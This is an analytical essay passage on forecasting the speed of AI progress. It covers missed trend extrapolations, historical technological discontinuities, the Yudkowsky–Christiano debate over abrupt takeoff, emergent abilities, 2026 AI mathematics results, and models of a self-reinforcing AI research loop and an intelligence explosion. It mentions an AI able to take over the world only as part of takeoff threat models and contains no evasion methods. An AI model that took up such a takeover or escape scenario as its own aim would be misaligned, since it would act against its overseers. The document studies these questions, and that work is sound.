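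Simple extrapolations have missed in both directions. Epoch AI once estimated that the top index score rose 8 points a year before April 2024. At that pace, it would have risen from 126.5 in February 2024 to about 145 in June 2026. It reached 162.5, so the gain was roughly twice as large as expected. If task length doubles with every five index points, the difference of about 17 points corresponds to tasks 11 times as long as the extrapolation implied.

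METR's first trend for task length also underestimated progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, the best model a year later would have had a horizon of 3.3 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, and the low end of its confidence interval was 5 hours.

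Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency had a similar problem. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of around 2050 for when AI would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Later studies put the gain at threefold a year or more. Over six years, Cotra's rate compounds to about a fivefold gain and the later rate to more than 700-fold, a difference large enough on its own to move the forecast by many years.

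Prices per token fell more slowly than the earlier trend implied. The slowest of Epoch AI's 2025 series fell 9-fold a year. At that rate, prices would have fallen 27-fold in the 18 months from January 2025. In Zhu's data for roughly that period, the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability became only about two to three and a half times cheaper per token, depending on the level. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies set their thresholds differently.

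| Extrapolation | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index, February 2024 to June 2026 | 145 | 162.5 |
| Task length, February 2025 to February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 12 hours |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2020 to 2026 | about 5-fold | more than 700-fold, at threefold a year |
| Price per token at fixed capability, January 2025 to July 2026 | 27-fold fall | 2- to 3.5-fold fall |

Farmer and Lafond's formula can indicate how surprising two of these misses are, if their straight-line fit for K also applies to AI. METR's original trend was based on about six years of data, so the standard error for a one-year forecast is about 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and the miss was 1.3. The price series had less than two years of data, and its miss of about eight- to thirteenfold is less than one standard error.

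## Checking for jumps in the history of technology and in AI

Farmer and Lafond's formula treats a sudden breakthrough as another random shock. If technologies sometimes jump much further than the formula predicts, a smooth past is a less reliable guide to the future than their error ranges imply. Christiano's claim that AI will progress without discontinuities therefore depends on how rare such jumps have been, and on whether AI resembles the technologies that had them.

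### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, from readers, online questions and a cash bounty. Its researchers then looked for historical data on some of them. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, they compared each new data point with the trend before it:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − years since the last value

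Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value was not a plausible continuation of it.

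AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. These trends contain 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress, of which 39 are large. Only 14 are both large and robust, and these came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
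| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
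| The material YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | more than 100 |

### Nuclear weapons and the Atlantic flight

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT per kilogram to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. On a logarithmic scale, the jump from 2 to 4,500 is 5.6 times as large as the rise from 0.5 to 2, so it equals about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts used more exact dates and values and calculated about 7,000 years.

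The cost of explosive power shows no such jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that in 1946 an additional bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development included. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also puts the two costs close together during the war, but calculates that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths. Cost per ton is the closer equivalent of the price of fixed performance in AI, but power per kilogram also matters to an air force that can load only a few tons onto each plane.

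Anyone who tracked both the speed and the range of planes could have predicted the jump made by the 1919 flight. Alcock and Brown crossed the ocean in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the best passenger liners. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane could already fly at 30 miles an hour, about as fast as the record liner of 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record, and all of that progress showed up in the record at once when they could fly far enough.

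### How far the counts apply to AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as an upper limit, since it looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examined 50 technologies chosen with less regard to whether they had jumped, and judged that 12 had plausibly had a big jump. Assuming a third of these would prove to be large and robust on closer study, the essay estimates that four of the 50, or 8%, had such a jump. A commenter called that estimate reasonable but possibly too high.

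The method can also miss jumps. It needs at least two earlier data points, so an entirely new ability has no trend to depart from. Some records cover only short periods. The measured size of a jump also depends on the assumed curve. The size of British warships followed something close to a hyperbola until the 1860s. If AI Impacts had extrapolated that curve, the Great Eastern would have been only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend instead of 400.

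The biggest problem with applying this definition to AI is that it measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so the same jump counts for fewer years when progress is already fast. The leap from chemical to nuclear explosives was about 2,250-fold. That equaled 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosives, but it would equal only 22 years of Moore's law, or three years of AI prices falling 13-fold a year. A price falling that fast would have to drop about 140-billion-fold at once to jump ten years ahead of its trend. AI could therefore change abruptly without producing even a moderate discontinuity by this definition.

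The survey covers two AI trends. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018, and a 2008 rating stands out even though it was only four years ahead. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though that trend had only two earlier years of data. Its lead was enough to turn most of the field toward neural networks.

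The frequency of jumps also depends on whether one counts by time or by progress. The trends averaged one large robust jump per thousand years, which suggests a chance of about 1% in a decade. But such jumps made up 14% of all the progress in the survey. The 14% figure is probably the better guide to a technology that makes so much progress each year, although both figures come from trends that AI Impacts chose because they might have jumped.

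Jumps were most common in features that weren't a product's main purpose. Grace counted 4.6 jumps of at least ten years per trend for product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. For example, the Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and didn't care about altitude for its own sake.

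### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's replies

Christiano's case for smooth progress relies on this difference between what people try to improve and what they don't. Christiano argues that if a developer can raise some amount of money to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on an AI that could transform the world, and made enormous profits in those six months. Competition should therefore lead developers to build less advanced versions before any very valuable invention.

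Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this argument at length. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, but denied that its impact is only slightly smaller. For example, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. He added that the slightly worse version may come only hours or days earlier, which would leave no time to profit from it, let alone for the world economy to double over four years.

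Yudkowsky also objects that people choose the smooth measure afterward. Anyone looking back on a sudden change can find some quantity that rose steadily throughout, but that quantity was little help in predicting the change unless someone knew which level mattered. Christiano answered that gradualists can make predictions about benchmark scores, revenue or the number of jobs that AI does, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure. This is a fair request, because a theory that predicts jumps only on unnamed measures is almost impossible to test. But Yudkowsky's objection still applies to forecasters who follow a convenient measure and then draw conclusions about a different one.

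Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a jump in playing strength, though it contained little new technology. Christiano attributed the jump to spending, since few people had worked on computer Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. In his view, such jumps should become rare once an industry invests trillions of dollars.

Investment doesn't always prevent jumps, however. The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's output on the atomic bomb within a few years after physicists concluded that one was feasible. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the size of the expected leap may explain the spending. If only a huge outlay will produce a working bomb, spending a little every year makes no sense.

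### Planes, chain reactions and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky thinks the Wright brothers crossed a threshold, since their earlier prototypes couldn't fly under power at all. On the gradualist reading, the first plane was nearly useless and became valuable over many years of further work. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress, and that jump equaled 19 years. Christiano made the gradualist argument about Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, which he considered impressive but still too weak to be useful. The important question is whether the first working version of a technology arrives before or after the technology is good enough to change the world, and Christiano thinks it usually arrives somewhat before.

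A nuclear chain reaction is a clear case of a smooth input with an abrupt result. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor is k times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if k is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that a small improvement in AI could have a huge effect, especially on self-improvement.

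Measurements taken below the threshold can predict when the reaction will sustain itself, though. There, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, adds that nuclear weapons were so much stronger than TNT because they used nuclear instead of chemical energy, not because of this threshold. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The 7,000-year jump and the critical reactor are therefore separate examples, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

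The difference between humans and chimpanzees is the hardest case for Christiano's view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have helped with both remained unused. He expects AI developers to find such changes early, because they try to make their models useful. Yudkowsky answers that the case is still evidence about intelligence itself, because a fairly small number of genetic changes produced abilities in many fields at once.

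A later exchange, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, narrows the disagreement to whether AI developers would overlook simple, powerful changes as evolution did. Developers do sometimes overlook them. For example, Kaplan's mistaken advice on how to divide compute between model size and data went uncorrected for about two years, although correcting it needed no new invention. But the correction made training only a few times as efficient, a much smaller difference than the one between chimpanzees and people.

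Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found something to bet on. Yudkowsky gave slightly higher odds than Christiano that an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that by early 2026 essentially every frontier model had reached gold-medal level on the latest contest. Because Yudkowsky's and Christiano's probabilities were close, the result is only slight evidence for Yudkowsky's general view.

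### Emergent abilities

Researchers had a more technical version of this dispute in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2×10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. Gwern had similarly argued in the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate that GPT-3's error in predicting text continued an old trend, but that nobody could tell from the trend which error rate would make a model useful.

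In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring caused most of these jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the entire answer is correct. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the scores improved smoothly.

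If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps | All of 100 steps | All of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Partial credit makes progress easier to forecast, but it isn't always the better measure of usefulness. A proof with one wrong step out of 100 may prove nothing. If accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99% and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 0.003% to 37%, which is a real jump for someone who needs the proof.

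Later work found that scoring rules don't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's prediction error fell below a certain value, even with smooth scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models could do the task without it. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gives up to about ten months' warning.

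### Mathematics in 2026

The largest recent test for a jump comes from research mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

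The size of this jump by AI Impacts' measure depends on the earlier pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* provides one possible baseline. It used a different list, made up of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and found that about half of those still open are resolved every 100 years.

| Earlier pace | Time needed for 32 solutions | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Record year, four solutions | 8 years | 7.5 years |
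| Average of 1992 to 2025 | at least 35 years | at least 34 years |
| Half of open conjectures per 100 years | 56 years | 55 years |

The last two would count as moderate discontinuities, and the first wouldn't count as one. None is close to the Atlantic flight's 351-year jump, but the number of solved problems had also been rising much faster than the speed of ships, relative to the room left for improvement.

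Weaker results preceded the stronger ones, as Christiano would expect, but only by months. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to then, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). On 1 August the company announced ten more results. As of August, AI systems had solved only three of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released solutions to at least 372 of the 4,000 problems it had given its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing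 maths problems* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts 90 of them among the 500 most important open problems.

A steady improvement in ability could produce this pattern. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical open problem rise tenfold a year, starting from a success rate of 0.1%. Out of 4,000 problems, it would solve 4 at the start, 40 a year later and 364 a year after that. As with the range of early planes, progress below the threshold hardly shows in the record. There was also a stock of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, so a capable model could work through many of them at once.

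Part of the jump in results also came from a jump in effort, as Christiano argued for AlphaGo. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. But effort can't explain most of the jump if the solutions were as cheap as they appear. The ten August results cost about $2,000 in tokens in total, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, and the October solutions took an average of about three hours of reasoning each. Even if failed attempts cost many times more, developers could have afforded to run earlier models on the same problems.

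The public trends in inputs and benchmarks show no matching jump. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, from 2025. Zhu found that the market-wide price of a given capability did not fall from January to July. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency stop in 2025, so they don't cover 2026. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best public model was slightly below the trend line in mid-August. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October, which is fast but far smaller than the change in mathematics.

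These trends could have missed a jump, because the October results came from an unreleased model. In August, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how far Astra, which produced that month's results, was ahead of its predecessors in mathematics. METR's tasks also couldn't reliably measure the strongest models. A jump in underlying ability is therefore possible, but the number of solved problems can be explained without one.

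Either way, the episode supports Yudkowsky's objection to relying on smooth measures, because the number of solved problems surged while the public trends showed no jump. It is weaker evidence that such changes are unpredictable, because the mathematician Terence Tao correctly predicted this kind of change in late 2025, though without a precise date. He told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures.

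Mathematics may also be unusually prone to such jumps. Software can check proofs, so developers can train models directly on writing them, and a correct proof needs no factory, clinical trial or permit to be accepted as a result. The pace on this list can't last long. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would run out in a little over a year, and they are probably harder than the ones already solved.

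OpenAI could help settle whether ability itself jumped by running its older models on the same 4,000 problems with the same amount of computing power. If their success rates rose by a similar factor from each model to the next, the surge came from steady progress passing a threshold. If the older models solved almost nothing and the new one broke sharply from their trend, smooth trends on public benchmarks would give poor warning of what developers have not yet released. The company hasn't even published the list of problems its newest model failed to solve.

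## Checking for feedback: when steady growth becomes a takeoff

A jump raises a measure once, and growth may then continue at its old pace. In a takeoff the pace itself keeps rising, and the usual reason to expect this is feedback, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. Older technologies have feedback too. Cheaper solar panels sell better, and higher sales make panels cheaper still. For both panels and AI, growth accelerates only if the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A better panel has to attract more money from buyers before it leads to further improvements, whereas a better AI model can do some of the research that improves AI models.

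### The loop in an experience curve

Wright's law gives the cost of a panel as a·Q^(−b), where Q is cumulative production. How much people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which yearly sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If makers charge what panels cost them, yearly sales are D·cost^(−ε), where D is the size of the market. Yearly sales are also the rate at which Q grows, so

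dQ/dt = D·a^(−ε)·Q^(bε)

Dividing by Q shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to Q^(bε−1). Growth is exponential if bε equals 1 and hyperbolic if it exceeds 1. If bε is below 1, production keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.

Solar panels become about 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to a b of 0.32. A takeoff would therefore need an elasticity above 3.1. At that elasticity, when the price halves, buyers buy almost nine times as many panels and spend more than four times as much. Demand can respond this strongly for a while, as panels become cheaper than other sources of power in one country after another, but not indefinitely, because the world has a limited amount to spend on energy. Once buyers spend a fixed sum on panels each year, the elasticity is 1. Cumulative production then grows as time to the power of 1.47,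 or about 2.8-fold each time the elapsed time doubles.

Weaker feedback still amplifies growth from other sources. If subsidies or rising incomes make the market grow at a rate g, cumulative production eventually grows at g/(1 − bε). With an elasticity of 1.5, that is 1.9 times g. A technology can grow much faster than its market for decades, following a straight line on a logarithmic scale, without any tendency to take off.

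### The loop in AI research

For research, economists often use a formula that Charles Jones introduced:

dA/dt = k·I^λ·A^(1−β)

The percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is k·I^λ·A^(−β), where I is the research input per year and k is a constant. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, so the growth rate falls as A rises unless research input keeps growing.

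With human researchers, research input grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better methods reduce the compute needed to run models as well as to train them, then doubling efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. Research input, I, is then proportional to efficiency, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

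Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | about 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 months |

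An r slightly below 1 can still produce a very fast burst of progress. At r = 0.8, the loop slows down from the start, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in about two years, compared with more than six years at a rate of threefold a year. For a forecast of the next few years, the loop's initial speed can therefore matter as much as whether r exceeds 1.

The two loops match term by term:

| | Experience curve | AI research |
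|---|---|---|
| What improves | Unit cost | Algorithmic efficiency |
| What the improvement adds | Sales | AI researchers |
| What weakens the loop | Buyers' limited response to lower prices | Harder discoveries and duplicated work |
| Condition for acceleration | bε > 1 | r > 1 |
| What eventually ends it | Budgets and a saturated market | Chips, data and the limits of efficiency |

### Why computers did not make Moore's law take off

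For decades, engineers have used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, so the chip industry has had its own research loop. Its returns to research also looked high. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of chip density. Yet density grew at a steady 35% a year.

The missing ingredient was substitution. Better computers replaced only some of the work that went into chip research. One can write the research input as

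I = people^(1−s) × computers^s

where s is roughly the share of the work that computers do. If computers improve in proportion to A, growth accelerates by itself only if s·r exceeds 1. With an r of 5, that would take an s above one fifth. Growth didn't accelerate even though the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which implies that s·r stayed below 1. Computers took over drawing and simulation, while people still decided what to build, developed new manufacturing processes and ran the factories. A faster simulation also doesn't make a factory quicker to build.

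AI is new in that s could approach 1. Yudkowsky's imagined researchers, who think a million times faster than humans, are the extreme case. At an earlier stage, with AI doing half of the research, growth would accelerate by itself only if r exceeded 2.

### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is Sahal's calculation with research in place of production:

r = ln(yearly growth factor of efficiency) / ln(yearly growth factor of research input)

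Estimates of annual efficiency growth include 1.57-fold (Patel and Han), threefold (several statistical studies) and tenfold (Ho). Frontier developers' total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and training compute has grown fivefold a year. Combining these figures gives values of r both above and below 1.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Input grows 2-fold | Input grows 3-fold | Input grows 5-fold |
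|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The calculation has the same weakness as Sahal's because it gives a number whether or not research caused the progress. It also overstates r if some of the gains appear only as training runs grow, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Those gains would stop in a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

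Other researchers have looked at narrower fields with cleaner records. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) starts from an estimate of about 1.4 for image recognition. It raises this figure because better software also makes models cheaper to run and more capable, and lowers it because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power. The adjusted estimate has a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the table of doublings, ten doublings take 1,500 years at the low end of that range and less than three months at the high end.

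### Models of takeoff

Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to include such feedback loops in a full forecast. In it, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in three years. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the model ranks AI systems by effective compute. Davidson guessed that a system able to do every job would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, most likely around 10,000 times. How quickly developers close that gap depends on growing investment and AI's contribution to research.

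One of Davidson's examples shows why the last stretch could be so fast. It starts with 20,000 researchers who double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. Davidson assumes that harder problems will have raised the requirement to 4 million researcher-years by the time AI can do all the research. But a company that trained such an AI with 10^32 operations over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of its computing capacity. Divided among 100 million copies, 4 million researcher-years of work would take about two weeks per doubling, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

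The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, many of them guesses. The essay found it hard to remove the explosion by changing any single parameter except two: how much extra researchers get in each other's way, and how far AI can replace other inputs. A "conservative" set of values also removed it. Some of the guesses now look wrong. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's importance around 2034, and the essay said in 2023 that this already seemed too late.

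Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a different loop through the whole economy. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model also includes obstacles, such as the cost of expanding factories quickly, limited energy, and tasks that hold back production when everything else gets cheaper. By default, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight decides how much to invest, so investment may rise more steeply than it would with real investors. Optional settings add uncertainty and allow for research whose benefits go to others. The model leaves out data shortages and treats algorithmic efficiency as independent of scale.

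Forethought's 2025 analysis holds the stock of chips fixed to isolate the research loop. It estimates a roughly 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These probabilities depend on the wide range for r and on a guess about how much AI speeds up research at the start.

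*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, extends the argument to robots and factories, where it meets the experience curve again. If robots do all the work of building robots, the loop no longer depends on buyers. The number of robots built per year is proportional to the number of robots, and Wright's law reduces the work that each new one takes:

dQ/dt ∝ Q × Q^b = Q^(1+b)

Growth in solar panels is hyperbolic only if bε is above 1, but for robots that build robots, any b above zero is enough. Suppose the number of robots first doubles in a year, and each doubling cuts the work needed to build a robot by 20%. The next doublings would take 0.8 years, 0.64 years and so on, so infinitely many would fit into five years. If only half of b reflects true learning from production, as the wartime data suggest for some products, they would take about nine and a half years.

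Materials, energy and land are harder to expand than labor, but the derivation assumes they are equally easy. Learning also slows as a design approaches its physical limits, until research produces a new design. And no factory today runs without people. The formula is therefore a better guide to how growth could behave after full automation than to when full automation might happen. Research software needs no mines or construction sites, so most arguments about an early takeoff concern the research loop.

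### Whether more researchers help without more chips

AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments use chips. If a company's AI staff grows a thousandfold while its chips stay the same, most of the new researchers may have nothing to test their ideas on. Economists represent such bottlenecks with the formula

I = (w·L^ρ + (1 − w)·C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labor, C is computing power for experiments, w is the weight of labor, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much I grows as labor increases, with C fixed and equal weights.

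| Increase in research labor | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 6-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 32-fold | 4-fold |

Davidson set ρ to −0.5, a value borrowed from the parts of the economy that seemed most similar. With equal weights, even unlimited labor would then only quadruple the research input, and a feedback loop on fixed chips would soon die out. But the ceiling also depends on the weights, and it would be 100-fold if computing power had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The 2025 study of four AI firms couldn't determine ρ.

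Developers' behavior suggests that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. OpenAI also describes computing power as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

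One reply is that researchers can test ideas on small models. This works for many improvements, but small experiments would have undervalued the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Another reply is that higher algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments a fixed stock of chips can run also grows with A. That is true of experiments that must reach a certain level of performance, but not of those that must use a certain share of a frontier training run's operations. Nobody has published good data on how many of each kind progress requires.

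A third possibility is to choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill with eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. A model that matches the human expert's score with half the computing power gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best attempt on each problem by 24 experts, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

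The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This could ease the bottleneck considerably, because a company with a multiplier of 2.3 gets as much from its experiments as it would with 2.3 times the chips. But while newer models need far fewer experiments to reach a good result, their final scores, after they have used up their budget, have kept doubling every 14.6 months. The test also fixes the problems in advance, so it doesn't measure how well models choose what to study.

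### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against an abrupt economic transformation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products, and argue that the last two are limited by how quickly people and institutions can change. In one of their examples, factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

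This is a serious problem for the loop in GATE, where AI must raise output across the economy before the proceeds can pay for more AI. It is a weaker objection to the research loop, where the people using the tools work at the companies that build them. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August 2026 to $2,400 in October. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the economy even if AI research speeds up sharply. Very capable models would then exist for years before most workplaces changed much.

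### Faster tasks and faster progress

By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two- to four-hour tasks without help, but their success depended heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of the researchers' time.

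Experiments on single tasks show gains. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the study compared two AI models, the gain over working without AI could be larger. But it was a pilot with a single task, and success on that task is easy to measure by timing the script.

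Agents working alone did less well on a similar problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost them about $2,500 in labor. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from an already highly optimized version, and the best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets below $3,300, and some models were not cost-effective on any budget. The models tested were older than the ones behind OpenAI's October figures.

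Researchers' own estimates of their speedup are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey's sample size, wording and framing. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* found that developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

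That slowdown is out of date. In newer experiments, many developers no longer want to work without AI on the tasks where it helps most, so those tasks drop out of the comparison. In a February update, METR (2026) therefore called its newer estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound.

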